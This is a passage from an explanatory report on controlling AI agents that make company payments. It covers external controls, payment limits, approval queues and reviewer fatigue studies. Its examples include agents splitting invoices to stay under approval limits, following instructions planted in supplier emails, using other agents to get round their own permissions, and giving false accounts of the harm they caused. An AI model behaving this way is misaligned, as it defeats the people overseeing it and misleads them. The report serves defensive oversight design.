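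Nadella considers two other safeguards and finds neither sufficient. The first is reading the model's chain of thought, the text it generates as it reasons toward an answer. He calls access to this text non-negotiable but says the text isn't dependable, because nobody yet knows how to make it consistently reflect how the model reached its answer. The second is having one model check another, which he recommends as a test, though he warns that a company can end up with one black box monitoring another. He argues that the controls themselves must sit outside the model, citing a principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions.

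His seven rules translate to the payments agent as follows:

| Rule | What it requires | For the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model diversity | No model is the only basis for an important outcome or checks its own work | Something other than the agent's model checks the invoice |
| Observe everything | Each meaningful action leaves readable evidence that nobody can alter | The agent cannot edit the payment log |
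| Verifiability | Constant testing of the whole system, including failures and attacks | Staff send fake invoices with planted instructions |
| Independent controls | The company decides what a model can access and do | The firm writes the payment rules |
| Independent auditability | No model controls both the behaviour and the evidence about it | Auditors compare the log with bank statements |
| Containment | The company assumes the model is compromised, and an authorised person can stop it mid-task | The head of accounts payable can halt payments |
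| Incident disclosure | Those affected learn promptly what failed | Suppliers hear about misdirected payments |

Microsoft has a commercial interest in its chief executive's advice because it sells Agent 365 and MXC, which put that advice into practice. *Los contenedores de Microsoft para agentes de IA suenan bien* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) also criticized the preview of MXC in June, saying that the idea was sound but that Microsoft, as the seller, promised control without explaining what it would cost to put in place. Millward quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that MXC would "revolutionize how agents are built and deployed", but his endorsement doesn't resolve these concerns because Nvidia is a partner that has built its own agent software to work with MXC.

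Microsoft's interest in selling its products is a good reason to doubt claims about how well they work, but the main argument would hold even if Microsoft sold nothing. If a model can produce any output, and some outputs would cause serious harm, then whatever blocks those outputs must work regardless of how the model behaves. A firm can apply this principle by putting a few lines of its own code between the agent and the bank connection. The principle is decades older than the products, and the PocketOS case supports it, since the deletion succeeded because no limit stood between the agent and the data.

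The argument also counts against relying on Microsoft for everything. A firm that gets its model, agent software, control plane and audit records from one supplier has not fully separated supply from authority, even if they are separate products.

The essay overstates other points. An insider is one person, but a firm may run the same model in hundreds of agents, and a planted instruction that works on one may work on all of them. Controls for insiders are also weakest against misuse of access that the job requires, such as the payments agent's access. Nadella's conclusion that the most trustworthy system will be the one that lets people trust the model least also goes too far, because an outside check can enforce only rules that somebody has written. If an ordinary $3,000 invoice breaks no rule, the firm still depends on the model to detect that the goods never arrived.

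### Rules for the payments agent

Neither MXC nor Nadella's essay tells the firm where to set its limits. A folder or network restriction cannot help with amounts and suppliers, so the firm needs rules about payments themselves. A small set might look like this:

| Rule | What the check does |
|---|---|
| Amount | Allows payments up to $10,000 and sends larger ones to a person |
| Known supplier | Refuses the payment unless the supplier and account number match the approved list |
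| Changed bank details | Sends the payment to a person if the account number on the list changed in the past 30 days |
| Daily total | Holds further automatic payments once they reach $2 million that day |

If the rules conflict, the strictest applies. An $8,000 payment that passes the amount and supplier rules still goes to a person if the supplier's account number changed last week. Deciding which payments should go to a person is a separate problem.

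The daily cap matters most when the other controls fail, because it limits losses even if nobody predicted the cause. With only the amount rule, a badly compromised agent could send 1,000 payments of $10,000 in a day, or $10 million, without anyone's approval. If the average payment is $1,500, a normal day's 1,000 payments total $1.5 million. A cap of $2 million therefore leaves room for busy days and cuts the worst-case daily loss by $8 million.

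Small errors in how the firm builds the check can make these rules ineffective. The check has to count each payment towards the total as soon as it approves the payment. If it waits for the bank's confirmation, 20 requests that arrive together when only $10,000 remains could all pass, even if they add up to more than that. The agent must also be unable to edit the approved supplier list, or it could add a fraudster and then pay him.

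The rules would catch some of the 10 wrong payments a day and miss others. If a fraudster puts a new account number in an email, the check will refuse the payment because the number does not match the list. But a duplicate invoice for $3,000 from a known supplier would pass all four rules. The firm could add a rule that compares invoice numbers, but that rule would miss a duplicate with a new number.

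### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Rules applied to one tool call at a time have a more basic weakness. The simplest way round the amount rule is to split a payment. An invoice for $24,000 should go to a person for approval, but three payments of $8,000 each fall below the threshold. An agent might do this without bad intent, for example because it has instructions to pay invoices promptly and its large payments keep waiting for approval. The firm can add up payments to each supplier over a week, but it would still miss a payment split over two months.

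Other sequences involve different tools. Suppose the agent is also allowed to update suppliers' contact details. A fraudster posing as a supplier sends a new email address, which the agent records. A month later, he asks the firm to change the supplier's account number. A careful clerk writes to the address on file to confirm the change, and the fraudster replies that it is correct. The money then goes to the fraudster, even though the agent had permission to update the address and the clerk followed the procedure.

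The agent might also leak information without breaking a rule. It is allowed to read suppliers' bank details and to email suppliers, so it could email one supplier's bank details to another.

The firm cannot solve this by listing the bad sequences, because an agent with 20 tools has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible five-step sequences, not counting differences in amounts and recipients. A person who approves the calls one by one can miss a bad sequence for the same reason the software can.

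It is usually better to remove one of the permissions that make the sequence possible. Companies have long had different clerks edit supplier records and pay invoices, and the firm can divide the work between agents in the same way. If the payments agent cannot change contact details, the fraudster also has to get past a second agent or a person. A rule can also depend on what the agent has already done. For instance, once the agent has opened a supplier's bank details, the check could block its emails to other companies until the task ends. Such rules also block some harmless work. An agent that reads bank details for nearly every invoice could rarely email suppliers, so the firm might need to give the correspondence to a separate agent.

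### When an agent passes work to another agent

Dividing the work this way creates a new way around the limits. Suppose the payments agent isn't allowed to change account numbers, but a supplier-records agent is. The payments agent reads a fraudulent email and asks the records agent to make the change. If the system checks only the records agent's permissions, it will allow the request, and the payments agent will have caused a change it isn't allowed to make itself.

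People can use agents in the same way. In Nair's example, a company blocks an employee's computer from corporate data because the computer does not meet its security requirements. The employee may be able to get around the block by asking an AI agent to fetch the information from the inbox.

To prevent this, the check has to know who started the request and test the permissions of everyone in the chain. An action goes ahead only if all of them may take it:

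allowed actions = what the requester may do ∩ what the first agent may do ∩ what the second agent may do

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. Here, the payments agent may not change account numbers, so the records agent may not do so on its behalf. Each request needs a credential that identifies the whole chain. If the records agent passes on the request under its own name alone, the check cannot apply the formula and the log will show the wrong source.

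If the payments agent starts five helpers to deal with a backlog and each gets its own daily limit of $2 million, the firm's worst-case daily loss rises to $10 million. The helpers should share one limit, and their credentials should expire when the task ends. Stopping the payments agent should also stop its helpers.

A container can apply a similar principle on a single machine. Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* reported in June that Microsoft planned nested containers for agents that start other agents. Nesting would keep each new agent within the limits of the agent that started it. It would not restrict an agent on another company's server, because a firm using that agent controls only what it sends and which replies it accepts.

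The strict formula has a drawback, since companies often set up specialist agents to have access that others lack. The payments agent may need to check an account number without having permission to read the supplier records. The firm can let it send a supplier's name and an account number to the records agent, which returns only yes or no. A compromised payments agent could still try one number after another, so the firm would also have to limit how many requests the agent can send.

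## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

If one clerk had to approve all 1,000 payments the agent makes each day, the clerk would have about 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour day, and 99 out of 100 would be correct anyway. The firm therefore has to choose which payments are worth a person's time.

### Forbid, allow or ask

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a procedure for sorting actions. The control plane first blocks any action on a list of forbidden actions. It then allows any action on a list of low-risk actions and sends everything else to a person.

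The order of the checks matters when an action fits both lists. A $40 payment to an unknown supplier is well under the firm's $10,000 limit, but the control plane blocks it because it checks the forbidden list first. It also checks the allow list before sending anything to a person, so the firm has to write exceptions, such as recently changed account numbers, into the allow rule itself.

The remaining actions should all be of types that the firm has already defined. The control plane should still block any new type, as Oswal and Cadeddu's does, because a clerk has little basis for approving an operation that nobody at the firm has examined.

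### How far the firm can undo an action, and how much harm it can do

Huang and Zhou draw up the lists by asking whether anyone can undo an action and how much damage it does if it is wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), offers a finer scale for reversibility. It sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, from reading data to creating other agents. It rates drafting a document for a person as fully reversible, contacting a customer as hard to reverse, and moving funds as irreversible.

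For the payments agent, the two tests might give these results:

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Harm if wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Nothing to undo | Small, unless the data leaks | Allow |
| Put a payment on hold | Yes | A late fee | Allow |
| Email a supplier | Hardly | Could reveal bank details | Ask, unless the text follows a fixed template |
| Pay up to $10,000 to a known supplier with a long-standing account number | Often, by deducting it from the next invoice | Limited | Allow |
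| Pay more than $10,000, or pay an account number that changed in the past 30 days | Often not | Large | Ask |
| Pay an account that is not on the approved list | Rarely | Large | Forbid |
| Change its own permissions | Not reliably | Removes the other limits | Forbid |

Neither test is enough alone. If the firm used only Hsu and colleagues' scale, every payment would count as irreversible and all 1,000 would go to a person. If it looked only at the amount, it would miss that a mistaken $3,000 payment can usually be recovered from a regular supplier but usually not from a fraudster.

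The firm can also make an action easier to undo. If the control plane holds allowed payments until five o'clock, anyone who spots a mistaken payment before then can cancel it, so fewer payments need approval in advance.

Finer rules sort more accurately, but Huang and Zhou warn that they take more work to maintain. The firm can test a draft set of rules on last month's 22,000 payments by counting how many of the known errors the rules refuse, send to a person or allow. Suppose that on an average day the rules refuse 20 payments, send 80 to a person and allow 900. Of the day's 10 wrong payments, they refuse 2, send 4 to a person and allow 4. The escalation rate, the share of the agent's actions sent to a person for a decision, is then 8%.

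The firm could perhaps catch another one or two of the 4 that get through by lowering the approval threshold from $10,000 to $2,000, but the reviewer would then have several hundred payments a day to read.

### What a long queue does to the reviewer

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's care as the number of requests grows, and it can lead people to stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. Some had switched on a mode that approves everything to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user what the action would do. People report failures more often than successes, so these counts don't show how often approval works, but they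 do show that users may turn it off when prompts are too frequent.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens to a reviewer who keeps going. In this model, reliability is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action, and it depends on how many reviews the person has already done:

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

Here l is the number of reviews done and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number they can do before they become less careful. Up to that point, reliability is 1, so the reviewer catches everything. Each further review lowers it by 0.02 until it reaches 0.2, where it stays.

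If a reviewer has a capacity of 25 reviews, their reliability falls to 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 after 50 reviews and to 1 − 0.02 × 40 = 0.2 after 65. From then on, the reviewer approves four out of five dangerous actions.

Turan applied this formula to 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Software gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent those at or above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could therefore get through because the software never sent it or because the tired reviewer approved it. Turan varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

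| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when the software sent everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer with a capacity of 25 received all 125 actions, they reviewed about 60 of them at the lowest reliability. Sending only 80 actions (64%) cut that number to about 15. The software missed some dangerous actions, but the reviewer caught more than enough of the others to make up for it.

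This is a simulation, and no person reviewed any of the actions. Turan assumed the shape of the decline instead of measuring it, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. The set of actions is small and deliberately difficult, and one author decided which ones counted as dangerous. When Turan had an AI model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately, and the majority label matched the author's 74% of the time.

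The 64% figure is also no guide for a company, because Turan counted 83 of the 125 actions (66%) as dangerous. Even software that sorted the actions perfectly would have sent about two thirds of them to a person. By contrast, only 1% of the payments agent's payments are wrong.

What a company can take from the model is the way to think about a queue. If the firm's reviewers tired as Turan assumes, with a capacity of 25, the average reliability over a day would work out roughly like this:

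| Arrangement | Wrong payments in the queue | Average reliability | Wrong payments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer checks all 980 payments that the rules don't refuse | 8 | 24% | 1.9 |
| One reviewer checks the 80 that the rules select | 4 | 65% | 2.6 |
| Two reviewers check 40 each | 4 | 94% | 3.8 |

The shorter queue catches more errors here only because the rules are good at selecting wrong payments. If only 2 of the wrong payments were among the 80 selected, one reviewer would stop 1.3 of them on average, fewer than by checking everything. A firm that cuts its escalation rate without knowing where its errors are may therefore lose more than it gains. Adding a second reviewer helps in either case.

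The firm can measure its own reviewers instead of accepting Turan's curve. Turan intends the approach for judgments with no objective answer, and says that where the truth eventually comes out, a company should measure its reviewers against it. Many payment errors are discovered later, when a supplier complains or an auditor finds a duplicate payment. The firm can compare the errors its reviewers missed in their first 25 reviews of the day with those they missed after the 60th, and set the length of the queue accordingly.

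### An experiment with standing rules

Letting people set rules in advance is also meant to shorten the queue of approval requests, since the agent doesn't have to ask every time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Their task required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

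One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It allowed 8 and sent 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. The remaining participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

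| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for overreach that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for differences between the actions and their order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Standing rules cut requests by 40% but did not reliably save time.

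The main reason is that the participants' rules settled few decisions in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until the agent tries to act, and participants usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133. The other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

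Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. The category "spend money" covered both the airport ride that the user wanted and a lounge pass that nobody had requested, so "allow" would have let the agent buy the pass and "never" would have blocked the ride. That doesn't fully explain the choice, though, because 23 of 35 participants also chose "ask" for actions involving private information. Every such action was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing they wanted. They couldn't know in advance what the agent would try, and may have wanted to keep the choice open.

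People who had written rules approved more of the requests that reached them, which is harder to explain. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel that the dangerous part was over, but Yan's experiment cannot test this. Participants in all three groups reported about the same high sense of control, so a firm shouldn't take its reviewers' confidence as evidence that the approval step works.

In automated review, the model sent every case of overreach to a person, but people approved 46% of them. Sending the right cases to people therefore isn't enough if they approve requests too easily.

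The experiment provides little evidence about fatigue, because nobody saw more than 18 requests and the session took about 11 minutes. The group with the most requests also blocked the most overreach. That is consistent with Turan's model, in which a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would still be fresh at that point, but it shows that fewer requests are not better in themselves.

### What carries over to trained staff

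Yan's participants had no real money at stake and no training in the task. An accounts payable clerk has an order to compare with the invoice and a procedure to follow, and could lose their job over a mistake, so the gap at the firm probably wouldn't be the same 20.1 points. It could be smaller, or larger once the clerk has checked hundreds of invoices.

The weakness of "ask" rules does apply to companies, because it comes from what the rule does, not who writes it. If the head of accounts payable writes 20 rules and 16 of them send payments to a person, she has left most of her decisions to the clerks. Yan suggests that permission software should show which actions a rule would send to a person and estimate how often. A company can do this more easily than a private user because it has a record of past payments. It can also write narrower rules than "spend money", for instance by supplier,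 amount and age of the account number.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. When deciding what to let an agent do, the practitioners weighed the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. They were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access and stricter about sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. These criteria are sensible and close to Huang and Zhou's two tests. But practitioners also said that their scrutiny varied with trust and time pressure. The study relied on self-reports, so it can't show how many bad actions they let through.

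Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference. If a clerk has approved 50 payments to the same supplier, software could offer to turn that into an "allow" rule, and Yan proposes something similar. The firm should check a sample of the 50 payments before accepting the rule, because a clerk who had stopped reading the requests would have left the same record.

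Refusing one action is different from refusing a whole approach. Suppose an agent proposes to split a $24,000 invoice into three payments, and the clerk refuses. If the control plane records only that refusal, the agent may then propose four payments of $6,000. The clerk needs a way to forbid splitting altogether, or at least to pass the case to somebody who can change the rule.

### When to relax a gate

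When an agent is new, a company may not know which of its actions need a person's approval. Under graduated autonomy, the company starts with strict approval requirements and relaxes them for one type of action at a time, as the agent proves reliable at it. A good record of paying electricity bills wouldn't be enough reason to let the agent pay building contractors without approval.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system of agents for scientific computing that may read data and edit files in the user's own workflow folders without approval. The agents need a person's consent to submit any job or change files elsewhere. The developers would lift this requirement for a type of action, such as resubmitting a job after a repair, only on evidence that the agents do it reliably without human correction. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly suggests that an organisation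 could set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from a pilot to real work.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, turn the idea into a procedure. An agent begins by observing, then produces drafts in isolation, then proposes actions for approval, and finally acts alone under monitoring. After the observation stage, it moves up only if all of these hold:

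- The share of its outputs that people had to correct is lower than it was three review periods earlier.
- That share is also below a fixed limit.
- Enough of its outputs pass a quality score, if the company has a validated one.
- A person has authorised the promotion.

The agent automatically loses the freedom if corrections rise above a limit. Making demotion automatic but not promotion is sensible, because a wrong promotion can do far more harm than a week of unnecessary reviews. The requirement that corrections fall between the two periods is less sensible, because an agent with no corrections in either period would fail it.

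Weber and Taneja work for Pheo, which develops this approach. Their small pilot scored the quality of written answers but did not test whether the promotion rules prevent harm. They acknowledge the main weakness, which is that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking.

Hsu and colleagues would settle this by looking at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They also suggest planting wrong proposals to see how many the reviewers catch. If the logs show that people accept everything by reflex, the company should class the agent as working without approval, even if its settings require approval.

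### How much evidence is enough

Suppose the head of accounts payable wants to stop reviewing large payments that recur every month, such as rent. There are about 20 of these a day. Her clerks have checked 300 over 15 working days and found no errors.

By a statistical rule of thumb, if n independent checks find no errors, the true error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 payments, that limit is 1%, which is no lower than the agent's error rate on payments in general. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, she would need 3,000 error-free payments, which would take 150 working days.

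Even that assumes the clerks catch every error. If they catch only half of the wrong payments the firm plants to test them, the 3,000 checks count as only about 1,500, and the limit rises to 0.2%. The firm also has to record what happened after approval, because it may learn of a duplicate invoice only when the supplier's accounts department writes three months later.

The agent may change while the firm is collecting this evidence. Hsu and colleagues list changes that would normally void a record of reliability, including a new model that can alter the agent's behaviour, a more consequential type of action, and the removal of an important control. If the firm replaces the agent's model twice a year, it might never collect 150 working days of evidence on the same agent. It can gather evidence faster by testing each new version on old invoices whose outcome it already knows, without sending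 any money, but old invoices won't contain the newest frauds.

This limits graduated autonomy. Evidence builds up fastest for small, frequent payments, where a mistake costs little. It builds up so slowly for rare, very large payments that the firm should expect to keep requiring a person's approval for them.

When the firm relaxes a gate, it also stops collecting the evidence that justified doing so. Once nobody reviews the rent payments, the correction rate falls to zero however badly the agent performs. The firm should keep sending a random sample to a person, perhaps one in 20, and restore the gate if errors appear. It could use the same sample to estimate how many of the 900 payments a day that its rules allow contain errors.

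### Who should approve

The approver has to be able to tell whether a payment is wrong, so the right person depends on what might be wrong with it. If a supplier's account number has changed, a clerk can phone the supplier on a number the firm already had to check. If a builder wants $40,000 for repairs, only the manager who ordered the work may know whether the builder finished it. The chief financial officer has more authority than either but probably knows less about both payments. For very large sums, the firm might want her approval as well, after the people who know the facts have given theirs.

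The approver also needs time to review each request and the freedom to refuse it. A manager whose bonus depends on paying suppliers quickly is a poor choice, and so is anyone who would receive the money. If the approver is away, requests should go to a named deputy, and the system should refuse any request that nobody answers by the deadline. If it instead approved payments by default after 24 hours, the agent could make payments without review whenever the approvers were on holiday.

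Companies under pressure may require senior staff to approve AI-assisted work. In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's retail website, *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report about an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. The email reportedly said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) added that, according to CNBC, Treadwell had written of introducing "controlled friction" into changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site.

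Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. The reports rest on internal documents and Amazon's denial is specific, so whether the sign-off rule ever applied remains in dispute. Nobody has published evidence on whether such a rule reduced outages.

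Amazon does say that it added a different measure, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, after an earlier interruption at its cloud division. The Financial Times had linked that interruption to an AI coding tool, but Amazon attributed it to a misconfigured role, an error that it said could occur with any developer tool.

The reported sign-off rule would have selected changes for approval based on who made them and whether AI had helped. Those criteria are a weak guide to harm, because an AI-assisted correction to a help page is less dangerous than a change to the checkout that a person wrote without AI. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes another reported measure, 90 days of extra checks on about 335 systems that directly affect customers, including ordering and payments. This measure comes closer to Huang and Zhou's test of impact.

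Senior sign-off would also have concentrated the review work on fewer people. If 10 engineers each submit 10 AI-assisted changes a day to one senior colleague, that colleague has 100 to review on top of their own job. With peer review, each engineer would have 10 to review. A senior engineer might be more likely to notice that a change relied on advice from an outdated wiki, but only if the request included the source and the engineer had time to read it.

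## Helping reviewers catch bad actions

A firm can send the right payments to the right clerk for review and still lose the money if the clerk, like Yan's participants, approves requests too easily. Reviewers miss errors partly because errors are rare and partly because of what the approval screen shows them.

### Why people miss rare faults

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A clerk might overlook a duplicate invoice because the agent raised no warning, or approve a new account number because the agent marked it as verified.

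Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial plants, where operators' jobs had been reduced to watching a machine run. Drawing on earlier experiments, she concluded that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A clerk can likewise click "approve" hundreds of times without noticing what is being approved.

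Bainbridge also warned that operators who only watch lose the skills they need when something goes wrong. A clerk who hasn't processed an invoice by hand for a year may no longer notice an odd one. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual work in each shift, so the firm could have every reviewer process a few invoices by hand each day.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed later experiments and found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent it. People also monitored machines less well when they had other tasks to attend to. An email telling busy clerks to be more careful is therefore unlikely to help much.

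### How often users approve a coding agent's actions

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of its permission requests. By August, they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because most commands are harmless. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the payments agent's proposals. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented to them. A plan describes a whole piece of work, whereas a permission request usually shows one command, so users may find plans easier to judge or have more opinions about them.

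Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or in 13.6% of cases. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

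Anthropic had an interest in this result because it used it to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work, though the difference would have to be large to make 13.6% a good result. The figure for the automated check needs more caution. In March, Anthropic reported that the check had missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, and wrote that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

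Many users eventually stop approving actions one by one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic analysis of Claude Code. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This report calls that a move from human in the loop to human on the loop.

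That may be a sensible choice, but an interruption rate doesn't show whether people step in at the right moments. People supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of the interruptions, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews with 17 developers, which also suggest that people oversee agents by spot-checking and using rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything.

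### What an approval request leaves out

Even a careful reviewer can't judge what the request doesn't show. One of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concerns a request to run setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

Reviewers can't count on the agent to reveal the damage afterwards. In cases of harm or demonstrated attack where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of the time it carried on as if nothing had happened, and 11% of the time it gave a false account. Where users' awareness was known, they noticed the harm at once in 83% of cases, later in 10% and not at all in 8%. The true share of unnoticed cases is probably higher, because people rarely report harm they haven't noticed. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved damage that nobody could undo.

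The researchers propose showing users the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. Their file system keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user has seen which files changed and accepted the result. On 112 routine tasks, it required fewer decisions from users without lowering the success rate. This works for files, but someone has to review a payment before it leaves the bank.

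### Four approval screens compared

Some approval requests look harmless even when they describe the action accurately. Suppose a manager tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies full invoice rows into report.csv, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and the action is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file earlier.

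In November 2026, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, published an experiment built around requests like this. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and had each of them make 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

- The plain prompt gave a short description of the action.
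- The detailed prompt added particulars, such as the exact file and recipient.
- The full log also showed the user's original instruction and every earlier step in order of time.
- The summary of consequences contained the same facts as the full log, but stated their combined effect just above the buttons.

| | Plain prompt | Detailed prompt | Full log | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
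| Safe requests refused | 8.3% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from simply showing people the evidence. They approved unsafe requests 22.5 percentage points less often with the full log than with the plain prompt. Refusals of safe requests rose by only about 4 points, so people were not just refusing everything more often.

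Arranging the same facts into a summary may have helped reviewers further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the summary than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Reviewers also took about five seconds less per decision. A firm that already shows its reviewers a full log can therefore expect a summary to save some time, but it may not help them catch more errors.

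Hossain and colleagues designed the summary around four principles. Suppose the payments agent has split a $24,000 order into three payments and is asking to make the last one:

| Principle | What the clerk would see |
|---|---|
| Repeat the original instruction word for word | "Orders above $10,000 need a person's approval." |
| Show the exact action that will run | $8,000 to the account ending 4417, for invoice 308 |
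| State the combined effect | "With two earlier payments, this brings the total for one order to $24,000." |
| Let the reviewer check every claim, and show gaps as gaps | Links to the order and both payments, and "No delivery record found" |

The details of the action come from the control plane's records, not the agent's description, and the software checks again if they change after approval. Anthropic similarly keeps the agent's own explanations out of its automated check, so that the agent can't use them to cause a bad decision. The combined statement describes the effect without calling it a violation, so the clerk still has to compare it with the instruction.

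The summary did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the summary and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too short for such cases and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step explanation.

The summaries in the experiment were also correct, which a company can't guarantee. In a separate test without people, the monitoring software that would supply the facts flagged 107 of 120 violations. It missed 7 and reported the other 6 as unknown. When some records were missing, it flagged only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers notice when one of these summaries is wrong.

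### The same figures for 1,000 payments a day

If the firm's clerks reviewed every payment and performed like the volunteers, a day would look like this:

| Screen | Reviewing time | Wrong payments approved, out of 10 | Good payments refused, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.5 hours | 5.5 | 82 |
| Full log | 10.7 hours | 3.2 | 124 |
| Summary | 9.2 hours | 2.4 | 140 |

The times treat the median decision as the average. A few slow decisions would push the real totals up.

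With the summary, the clerks would refuse about 148 payments, and 140 of those refusals would be mistakes. Somebody would have to look at them again, or suppliers would wait for their money. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which examines AI models that check other models' work, weighs the two kinds of error by their cost. For the firm, the calculation is:

daily cost = wrong payments approved × cost of each + good payments refused × cost of each

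Switching from the plain prompt to the summary would stop 3.1 more wrong payments a day and add 58 mistaken refusals. Before counting reviewing time, the switch saves money if a wrong payment costs more than about 19 times as much as a mistaken refusal. If a wrong payment loses $1,500 and rechecking a refusal takes $20 of a clerk's time, the switch prevents about $4,600 in losses a day and adds about $1,200 in rechecking. The difference would cover the extra 4.7 hours of reviewing at any normal clerk's wage.

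The firm could also use the summary only for the 80 payments that its rules send to a person, 4 of which are wrong. At the same rates, the clerks would spend about 44 minutes, approve one of the 4 wrong payments and refuse 11 good ones. The rules would still let through 4 other wrong payments, so the firm would send 5 wrong payments a day instead of 2.4, but reviewing would take about a twelfth of the time.

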